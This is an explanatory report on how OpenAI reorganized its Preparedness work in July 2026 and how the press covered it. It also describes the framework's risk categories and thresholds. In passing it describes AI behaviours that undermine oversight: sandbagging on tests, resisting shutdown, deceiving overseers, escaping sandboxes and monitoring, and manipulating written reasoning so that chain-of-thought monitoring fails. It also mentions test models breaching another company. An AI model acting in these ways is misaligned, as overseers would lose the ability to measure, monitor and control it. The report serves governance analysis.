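# How OpenAI redistributed its preparedness work in July 2026, and which reports of the change it disputes

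## What the Preparedness team did before July 2026

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to find out whether its AI models could help cause a catastrophe, and to design protections in case they could. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson replied, in a statement that now appears at the top of TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

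OpenAI told a journalist in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, so describing the Preparedness team as one self-contained unit was probably already a simplification by the summer of 2026.

### The team's job

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. The team, led by MIT professor Aleksander Madry, would connect the work of assessing what new models can do, building evaluations (structured tests), and internal red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points). It would also forecast risks and write a policy for developing models in light of them. That December, OpenAI first published the Preparedness Framework, which became its set of rules for this work.

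An OpenAI employee who posts as leopold told the Effective Altruism Forum that the Preparedness team would be "the main team doing evals, forecasting, and risk assessment for catastrophic risk". One reader asked whether senior managers would really stop their research if the team concluded that they should, and later complained of getting no answer. The question was fair, because the team supplied evidence but did not make the decisions. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI gave the team the technical work of probing the limits of what models can do, running the evaluations and compiling the results into reports.

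Tests for dangerous capabilities, unlike ordinary benchmarks, are meant to show how much a determined attacker could get out of a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings, with the best available scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps). The routine tests are automated, and each has a preset score that counts as a sign of possible danger. OpenAI can also order a closer examination, called a "deep dive", which might involve experts attacking the model by hand, a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders. The company treats even these results as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a way to get more out of the model.

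Biology is the simplest example of how a test result leads to a safeguard, because OpenAI has published an outline of its biology test. The questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. If a new model scores above a preset threshold, the testers report the score, along with anything that might make it misleading, to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee. If SAG concludes that the model could give a beginner real help toward making a known biological threat, the model counts as High in that category. OpenAI must then protect the model with security controls that meet a set standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. OpenAI might train the model to refuse requests for help making biological threats and to resist attempts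 to get around those refusals. It might also monitor use and stop people who get past the refusals, or give access only to users it trusts. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses how to measure its effectiveness and the minimum it must reach. The model may well keep the ability, since OpenAI holds that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability.

Forecasting matters because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI's rule is to start building them when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has. The company did this in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it set out steps to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls.

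### What the Preparedness Framework measures

The framework covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A tracked category is an area of capability that OpenAI measures for every frontier model. To become one, an area must meet five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in that way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Since April 2025, three areas have qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

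Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. Several of the cybersecurity definitions depend on zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Tracked category | High | Critical | What High requires |
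|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to equipment, carries out the full making of a threat with no human involved | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal alone | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
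| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Security controls |

The thresholds differ most plainly in the biology row, where High concerns beginners and known threats, while Critical concerns experts and new threats. For self-improvement, OpenAI illustrates Critical with a jump like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in just four weeks, which implies that similar progress took about twenty weeks in 2024. The worry at that level is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, until new risks appear faster than OpenAI can find them through its oversight. High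 in this category triggers only security controls. OpenAI treats it as an early milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the much larger safety and security investments that Critical would require.

A High rating restricts release and requires security during development. For a Critical rating in any of the three categories, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet worked out what those would be.

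According to the same analysis, cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI reasons that a model that can both hack and act alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, leaving OpenAI unable to track the other risks.

This clause has already caused a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which in February 2026 became the first model to reach High for cybersecurity. Safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out the misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards are required only when a model combines hacking ability with long-range autonomy, which it said this model had not demonstrated. The list of required safeguards contains no such condition,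 but the description of the risk beside it does. The critics seem to have the better case on a literal reading, though OpenAI's interpretation fits the rule's stated purpose. The dispute also shows that the framework leaves much to judgment even after testing is finished.

Below the tracked categories sit five research categories, which OpenAI studies without applying thresholds to them:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry through a long series of harmful actions without human direction.
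- Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in safety code.
- The nuclear and radiological category concerns help with making such weapons.

Some of these categories are included because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. Others would do no direct harm but could undermine the protections against the tracked risks. For example, a model that sandbags could make every other test result too low. OpenAI's response to sandbagging is to find a test that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Research on the nuclear category is limited because nobody can fully study weapons development outside classified settings.

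The team's original 2023 remit included persuasion aimed at individuals, and grouped nuclear and radiological threats with biological and chemical ones. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI removed persuasion, leaving it to be handled through its rules on model behavior and its investigations of misuse. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, saying they had played no operational part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He cited an earlier promise to test models after fine-tuning them (training them further) for risky fields such as bioengineering. Under version 2, testers should fine-tune a model where the expected level of access calls for it, such as when OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

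### Which version applied in July 2026

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, was in force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The companion sets a much lower threshold for harm, counting a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release. On the day of publication, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

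Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after OpenAI models under test breached the AI company Hugging Face and early signs suggested that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the model's Critical rating on September 1, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework and used that version's definition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, goes through safeguards stage by stage, from research to internal use to public release. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had not published a version 3 of the framework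 by early December 2026.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level, though it did not promise to. It then released Astra, the first model it has rated Critical, on September 3 with version 2 still in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new safeguards in some detail, including encryption of the model's saved copies and monitoring of its reasoning. But version 2 had left the general standard for Critical blank, and OpenAI had not filled it in by the time the company first needed it.

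### Who led the team

Aleksander Mądry ran the team for less than a year. In written testimony for a Senate forum in December 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, he described it as the group driving the company's work on catastrophic risk. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee later told Obsolete, a newsletter on the politics and economics of AI, that the move was particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over as head, and Tejal Patwardhan, one of the team's first members, began managing it day to day.

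Candela's exit in the spring of 2025 is the closest precedent for the 2026 change. In mid-April he announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on an OpenAI team working on healthcare, returning to hands-on coding after years in management. His profile now listed him as the former head of preparedness. OpenAI had not announced the change. When Obsolete asked about it, a spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the framework and would probably keep some role in preparedness work.

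The spokesperson said that, after a reorganization, several teams now did the preparedness work, focusing on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. OpenAI had also brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. The group's leadership would rotate, with one-year terms. Agarwal had led it for about two months and was, in the spokesperson's words, "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including deciding which protections a model needed. OpenAI published version 2 of the framework the same day, shortly after Obsolete had got in touch. Version 2 sets out the group's role but does not name its members. A former employee told Obsolete that even from the inside the safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working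 on it.

By April 2025 OpenAI had already made, and confirmed, a change close to the one the Financial Times would report sixteen months later. The work was split by function in the 2025 description, with measurement in one place and mitigation in another, but by subject in the 2026 reports, with one person responsible for biology and another for cybersecurity. The spokesperson in 2025 did not say that the Preparedness team no longer existed, and nobody seems to have reported that it didn't.

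It is not clear from public sources who led the team in the months after Candela, or whether anyone did. On December 27, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised for a new head of preparedness. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, and that the harms it would address included cyberattacks and damage to users' mental health. Mental health is not one of the framework's tracked categories, so Altman may have had a wider job in mind than the one Madry and Candela had done.

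The listing is also the best available clue to the team's size. According to Business Today (2025), the new head would lead "a small, high-impact team" for core preparedness research and work with OpenAI's Safety Systems organization and others to apply the framework throughout the company. That suggests a small core group with much of the work done elsewhere, which fits what the spokesperson had said in April. The listing doesn't show whether the core group had survived the 2025 reorganization or OpenAI meant to rebuild it, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a headcount.

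OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic as Head of Preparedness in February 2026, the same month that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High for cybersecurity. He had held the job for about five months when the reported change came. The post still existed, at least on paper, on May 28, when the Frontier Governance Framework listed the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems separately among the officers who could propose amendments to it.

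## What was reported in August 2026, and what OpenAI confirmed, clarified or disputed

The claim that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team comes from a single Financial Times article, published on about Friday, August 14, 2026. The Verge, Engadget, TNW and others repeated the claim over the next three days, each crediting the Financial Times, and OpenAI denied it on Tuesday, August 18. Because the later stories all drew on that article, they are not additional evidence for the claim. They also changed it, and by Monday some included details that the Financial Times does not seem to have reported.

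### The Financial Times report

The article described upheaval among OpenAI's executives as the company prepared to go public. Only a few sentences concerned the Preparedness team. Two Chinese outlets retold the article at length. *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), by the technology desk of the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技), appeared on the morning of August 16, Beijing time. *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, a separate account by 龙 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, dated the newspaper's report to August 15.

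The two accounts agree on what the newspaper reported about the team. According to several people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior employees within existing teams then took charge of preparedness in separate areas, such as biology and cyber. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, had moved to a job studying what recursive self-improvement means for safety. 凤凰网科技 attributes this to two people, and neither account gives a date for his move.

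The translations are less exact on details. One counts nearly six reorganizations at OpenAI in 2026 and the other nearly five, perhaps because the English said something like "nearly half a dozen". The versions differ more on an anonymous insider's remark about the mood at the company. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, an English summary on an Israeli technology news site, quotes "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". In 凤凰网科技 the worry is that the company is not taking safety seriously enough, and in 龙 it is that people are not ready. The basic claims about the team appear in all three versions, but these versions are weak evidence for the newspaper's exact phrasing.

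OpenAI told the newspaper for the article that it was moving at an extraordinary pace and was not afraid of changing its organization. Asked about Fidji Simo, its former head of applications, it said she was carrying out her new advisory role as planned. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, said that OpenAI had made changes to tie safety work more closely to model development. CTech presents his remark as a defense specifically of the Preparedness change, while the Chinese accounts do not make clear whether he meant that or the company's wider reorganization.

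None of these accounts includes a denial by OpenAI that it had disbanded the team. A newspaper would normally print such a denial beside the claim, and writers retelling the article in this much detail would probably have kept it. So OpenAI probably did not dispute the claim before publication, or the reporters did not ask the company about it in those words. If OpenAI could have objected and did not, the denial it issued a few days later is somewhat less credible.

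### How the story changed in the retelling

The Verge published a short version by Sunday. O'Brien's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* repeated the newspaper's claims about the team, the date and the division of its work by area. It also listed the recent departures of Chloé Bakalar, the ethics lead, Josh Achiam, the chief futurist, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety. IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), which follows O'Brien's article almost point by point, was online by 7:03 on Monday morning in China, still Sunday evening in New York.

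At this stage, reports began to differ on which teams had taken over the work. According to the accounts closest to its text, the Financial Times said "existing teams", but IT之家 wrote of existing *business* teams, and on Monday TNW wrote that decisions now sat with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product". The difference matters because a risk assessor inside a product team would work for people who want to release the product. The product-team version has no visible support. Neither Chinese account of the original article specifies the kind of team, and OpenAI's statement on Tuesday put the area leads under its head of safety.

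Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) applied the word "streamlining" to the team's reported end and referred to staff cuts. In 凤凰网科技's account, OpenAI explained recent executive departures as part of streamlining the organization before the share sale. That sentence directly follows the paragraph on the Preparedness team, so it could easily be read as covering the team too. This is probably how the mistake arose, though only one of the two Chinese accounts includes the sentence.

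Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (August 14, 2026) also attributed the executive departures to business strategy. It reported that Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic in selling AI to businesses. That strategy may explain the replacement of the revenue chief, but it does not necessarily apply to the people who test OpenAI's models for biological risk.

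TNW then took "streamlining" from Engadget, which it credited, and wrote that this was the company's word for the change. By then the word had passed through two newsrooms and no longer referred to the same thing. TNW did not repeat the report of staff cuts. It wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that Scandinaro was staying. The Chinese accounts don't mention layoffs from the team either.

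TNW also called Preparedness the third safety team that OpenAI had taken apart, after superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and AGI readiness, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. TNW did not count the mission alignment team, which 龙 and CTech both include in the history. With that team included, Preparedness would be at least the fourth, if the newspaper's claim is right.

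The claim also entered a public database as plain fact, without its qualifier. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary with the claim that OpenAI "dissolved" the team. The entry is dated August 16, two days before OpenAI's denial. Anyone using the monitor to count safety teams that companies have closed would need to treat this entry separately.

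### The origin of Jan Leike's remark

Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. O'Brien wrote that Leike had now told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favor of "shiny products". IT之家 and TNW repeated this, and TNW presented it as a blunt verdict on the latest news. A new interview with Leike would have added to the story, because it would have meant that a former head of safety research at OpenAI had condemned the 2026 change.

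Both Chinese accounts place the remark in 2024. 凤凰网科技 reports it as Leike's reason for resigning, and 龙 describes it as a public statement from the time of his resignation. The phrase also matches Leike's well-known post of May 2024, in which he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". So the Financial Times almost certainly quoted old words as background, and O'Brien took them for new ones. The complaint also became stronger in the process, because being ignored is a more serious charge than "taking a backseat".

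Preparedness work was still going on at OpenAI when Leike made his remark. Fortune (2024), covering that month's departures, cited a farewell note in which another employee, Krueger, made clear that many colleagues were still working on policy questions, including the development of the Preparedness Framework. Leike's remark is fair evidence that people who knew OpenAI well doubted its priorities two years before the reported change, but it cannot show what he thought of the change itself.

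### OpenAI's statement and the two corrections

In a two-sentence reply on August 18, OpenAI denied having disbanded the Preparedness team. It said it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Those areas are the framework's three tracked categories, two of which, bio and cyber, the newspaper had given as examples.

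The company did not name the leaders, mention Scandinaro or say whether anything had changed in July. It described only how things stood on the day, which is consistent with either a large change three weeks earlier or no change beyond one person's job.

Engadget was the first to correct its story, at 4:21 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, a little less than a day after publishing it. It changed the headline, included OpenAI's denial and apologized. Dent also added that Engadget "understands" Scandinaro's move to be the only change. The page's web address still contains the old headline.

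TNW followed about six hours later, but left its original article unchanged and put a note with OpenAI's statement above it. Alongside the denial, TNW cited the Financial Times report that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as bio and cyber, and described that arrangement as "not in dispute". It added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom the work reports. TNW admitted that it had not asked OpenAI for comment before publication and should have.

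These corrections are hard to reconcile. Engadget's account implies that one manager changed jobs, while TNW's implies that OpenAI had divided the work by subject and was objecting to the word "disbanded". If senior staff took over their areas at the end of July, Scandinaro's move was not the only change.

One way to reconcile them is to suppose that the area leads were already in place and carried on after their coordinator left. That would fit OpenAI's statement to Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work. It fits the newspaper's report less well, since in both Chinese accounts the senior staff received their areas after the team ended. The explanation depends on when the area leads took up their posts, and OpenAI's statement gave no dates.

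Each correction also goes somewhat further than what OpenAI said on the record. News outlets use "understands" for information they trust but cannot attribute to anyone. The most likely source here is OpenAI, in which case Engadget was repeating the company's own account without naming it. At most, Scandinaro's move was the only change to the team itself. It can't have been the only change to the safety organization as a whole, because Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July as OpenAI folded safety back into research, according to TNW. The team's place in the company was therefore changing at about the same time.

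TNW's phrase "not in dispute" is safer but still rests on an inference. OpenAI confirmed that each area had a leader, but not that those leaders sat in separate, existing teams. Three people who all report to the head of safety could just as well be working together.

TNW's note is more informative than Engadget's correction because it separates the disputed word from the reported arrangement. But the article below the note still opens by saying that OpenAI "shut down" the team. It also still claims that under the old structure a named team owned the decision about a model at the Critical threshold. That was never right, because the Preparedness team supplied evidence for others to decide on. Engadget's correction is more useful to people who see only the headline.

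Neither outlet had its own sources for the original claim, so Engadget's apology shows that it no longer wanted to stand by a borrowed headline, not that the Financial Times was wrong. The Financial Times had not retracted its report when TNW wrote its note on August 18. A news-feed copy of O'Brien's article does not include a denial, but such copies often miss later edits, so it is weak evidence of what The Verge did next.

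### The claims compared

| Claim | Who reported it | OpenAI's answer | How well it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team | Financial Times, from several people; repeated by O’Brien, Dent, TNW and CTech | Disputed outright | Unresolved, and dependent on the meaning of "disbanded" |
| It happened at the end of July | Financial Times; repeated by O’Brien and TNW | Unanswered | Plausible for some change, but no one has given an exact day |
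| Senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as bio and cyber | Financial Times; repeated by the others | Clarified: there are leaders for three areas, all under Jain | The division by area is solid; the separate teams and the date are not confirmed |
| Scandinaro stopped leading preparedness | Financial Times, from two people; repeated by O’Brien and TNW | Not mentioned in the statement | Very likely true, since Dent's correction accepts it |
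| OpenAI called the change "streamlining" | Dent; repeated by TNW | Unanswered | Probably a misreading of a comment about executives |
| There were staff cuts | Dent | Unanswered | Unsupported; TNW found no sign of lost jobs |

The end-of-July date is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests, because reports attach it to the claim that OpenAI disbanded the team, which the company denies. The Chinese accounts give no separate date for Scandinaro's move. TNW estimates that he held the job for about five months, which is consistent with a July departure but does not establish one. If OpenAI is right that only Scandinaro moved, he presumably did so at the end of July, but that is a guess.

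Several anonymous people made the central claim, and one spokesperson disputed it on the record. The anonymous sources may have seen the change firsthand or heard about it from colleagues, and nothing public shows which. The spokesperson had better access to the facts but also had an interest in how they sounded. Because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, it had good reason not to make a plainly false statement. It also had good reason to avoid the word "disbanded" a few weeks after its models had broken into another company's systems. Both sides could be honest if they meant different things by "disbanded".

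### Three meanings of "disbanded"

A newspaper reader could take "disbanded" to mean that the team's work has stopped, that the team no longer has its own head, or that the team no longer exists.

The preparedness work continued, and the Financial Times never reported that it had stopped. Its article described people taking the work over, and CTech stated that OpenAI had not eliminated it. Astra's Critical rating in September also suggests that the work continued, since somebody had to produce the evidence for it. OpenAI was right to object insofar as a headline about disbanding a catastrophic-risk team may well lead people to think that the assessments have ended.

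As of mid-August, the team probably no longer had its own head. Two people told the Financial Times that Scandinaro had moved to other work, and Engadget kept that part of the story when it apologized for the rest. OpenAI's statement is consistent with this, since it describes three leaders who report to the head of safety, with no head of preparedness between them. The company did not explicitly say that the post was empty, and it may have intended to fill it. But if it had already appointed a successor, naming that person would have been the easiest way to rebut the story.

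The loss of a head would matter even if everyone else stayed where they were. Until the summer, one person below the head of safety was responsible for looking across all three categories. TNW inferred that no single team now "holds the whole picture", but Jain may do so as head of safety, alongside the role's other duties.

Whether the unit still exists is the hardest part to settle. OpenAI's handling of its mission alignment team in February 2026 offers a comparison. The team had promoted the company's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and that its leader, Achiam, would become chief futurist. Ropek (2026) wrote in TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the company had confirmed the members'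 move to other roles.

In both cases, the team's leader moved to a new role with a broad research theme, but less is known about what happened to the rest of the Preparedness team. For the mission alignment team, Platformer had a headcount, and OpenAI confirmed in general terms where the members had gone. Accounts of the Financial Times report mention only senior staff taking charge of areas, and don't give the Preparedness team's size or say where its ordinary members went. If those members now work in separate groups under separate managers, the same thing happened to them as to the mission alignment team, whatever OpenAI calls it. If they still work together under Jain, the company's denial is correct in the ordinary sense of the word.

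OpenAI's August denial carries some weight because the company's openness in February shows that it does not automatically reject reports of this kind. But the stakes were lower in February, when the report concerned the mission alignment team, which had seven people and no formal part in deciding whether a model was safe to release. The Preparedness team shares its name with the company's main safety rules.

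The most likely explanation is that the two sides were describing different things. People inside OpenAI may have used "the Preparedness team" for the small core group that Scandinaro managed, which then lost its manager and may have stopped being a separate team. The spokesperson may have meant everyone who does preparedness work, whom OpenAI had described in 2025 as spread over several teams. If so, the newspaper's sources had noticed a real reorganization, and the company could still deny the headline in good faith. A list of the core group's members in June and their managers in August would show whether this explanation is correct, but OpenAI's statement included neither.

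## Who now holds each area of risk, and whom they report to

OpenAI's August 18 statement named Saachi Jain, the head of safety, but none of the three area leads, the senior people under Jain who are each responsible for one area of risk. It has since published a good deal about the risks, often under its own name instead of a person's.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a job description for an area lead either. The closest is its December 2025 advertisement for a head of preparedness. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the new head would lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework. An area lead presumably does the same for one tracked category. Going by the framework, that would mean choosing the tests and the scores that count as warning signs, predicting when a model might cross a threshold,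 getting safeguards built in time, and bringing the evidence to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal committee that recommends a decision.

A lead with a staff of testers and engineers could do most of this directly, but one who only coordinates people in other managers' teams would have to negotiate for much of it. OpenAI hasn't said which kind of lead it has.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has been the most visible of the three areas since August, because OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical. The company's September 1 post on Astra is the best available source on what the cybersecurity lead does, though it does not name the lead.

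The testers used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, the testers built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws outside the test that V8's maintainers did not yet know about.

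Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong defenses. The model built one attack that escaped the browser's sandbox as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

One of the two definitions of Critical requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's published examples cover far fewer, and the company based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole, so somebody had to judge how far a few successes implied many more. That judgment was probably cautious. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework, the companion document it wrote for regulators, that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

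The cybersecurity lead also depends on the people who train Astra to refuse harmful requests, the people who run the monitoring, and the people who decide which customers to trust. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against the requests Astra doesn't refuse, OpenAI also uses automated filters, closer monitoring of accounts it considers risky, and limits on who can use the most advanced features.

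Cybersecurity is also a business for OpenAI. The company's safety news page, *Safety*, lists the November 5 launch of a model called GPT-6 Cyber as a product announcement. Any restriction the lead asks for may inconvenience customers who defend networks for a living. OpenAI admitted in September that Astra's safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately wanted.

### Biological and chemical risk

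OpenAI has drawn much less public attention to its biological and chemical work since August. In its first warning about Astra, OpenAI cited its June 2025 biology safeguards as the precedent for its planned cybersecurity work. The safety news page lists nine items between October 7 and November 9, 2026, and none of their titles mentions biology or chemistry. This is weak evidence about the work itself, because two of the nine are updates on particular models, and OpenAI normally puts its biological test results in such documents.

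Neither OpenAI's statement nor the TNW and Engadget reports on it named the lead. Someone may well have been credited as the lead in a system card (the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model) or spoken at a conference in that role.

The job probably focuses mostly on biology. OpenAI's companion document gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because a biological attack could do more harm. The lead also has to watch for models that could carry out every step of making a threat using laboratory equipment, which is one of the framework's two routes to Critical. Models may be getting closer to that ability. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned that AI models increasingly direct robots in places such as scientific laboratories. Pachocki also saw a growing risk that AI would help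 engineer pathogens.

### AI self-improvement

OpenAI published two long pieces on self-improvement on September 6, neither from a named area lead. The first appeared under the company's name, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, gives its title as *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Pachocki signed the second, an essay.

The unsigned post contains the kind of measurements a self-improvement lead would need. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of effort from agents (AI systems that work through a task by themselves) for every workday of human labor. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

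These figures do not show how close OpenAI is to its Critical threshold, which requires the full automation of research. Kahn's article opens by describing the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI's wording refers to effort, and agents can put in a lot of effort without producing much. The post has evidence that full automation was still some way off. A person had to step in at least once in most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and researchers handed over very little of their high-level planning.

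OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human help. Such a system would come close to the Critical threshold and might cross it. If it did, the framework would require OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the self-improvement lead may have until early 2028, or less, to work them out. OpenAI conceded in the post that it does not yet know how to reach recursive self-improvement safely.

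Part of the difficulty is that one of the main tools for monitoring such systems is becoming less reliable. OpenAI monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to Kahn, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which has a section on pacing recursive self-improvement, argues that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning or finish some complex tasks without any. An area lead therefore could not show that an automated researcher was safe just by reading its chain of thought.

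### Dylan Scandinaro's new role

According to the Chinese retellings of the Financial Times article, Dylan Scandinaro, the Preparedness team's former head, now studies what recursive self-improvement means for safety. TNW called his new assignment narrower than the old one and, by most accounts, harder. None of these reports gives his new title or names his manager.

He could be the unnamed lead for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's statement. His work covers the same subject, and he knew the framework well. OpenAI described the leads as "research leaders", which would fit a manager who had just moved into research.

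But if Scandinaro now led the self-improvement area, the company had a good reason to say so. It was answering a story about the end of its catastrophic-risk team, and it could have replied that the team's former head was now running one of the three areas. The spokesperson did not mention him. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the corrected version of Dent's article, treats the end of Scandinaro's time as head as the only change to the team. If he had taken over self-improvement from someone else, there would have been at least two changes. Studying the implications of self-improvement also sounds different from leading the area. An area lead has to test particular models and get safeguards built before a deadline, whereas someone could study those implications for years without testing a model that is about to launch.

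A separate research role seems somewhat more likely, but this is an inference from what OpenAI left out and from a few translated phrases, and a brief clarification from the company could overturn it.

If Scandinaro leads the area that tests models for self-improvement, he reports to Jain, and the person who most recently oversaw all preparedness work is still part of it. If he has a separate role, someone else is responsible for that testing, and he may not work under the head of safety.

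### From the area leads to the chief research officer

The management above the area leads took its present form in July 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Zeff reported in WIRED that Glaese had been vice president of research and head of alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. Glaese would become vice president of research and safety. Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, would be interim head of safety systems and report to Glaese.

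Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told staff that week that he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and taken over the post in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to help found another AI company. Jain was the third person to run safety systems in about two years. According to an earlier Next Web article, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Heidecke's work had included the preparedness evaluations.

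The area leads report to Jain, as OpenAI confirmed in its August statement. Jain reports to Glaese under a memo that WIRED saw. Glaese probably reports to Chen. The clearest source for this is a commentator's newsletter, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, but a vice president of research would normally report to the head of research, and Chen announced the new post.

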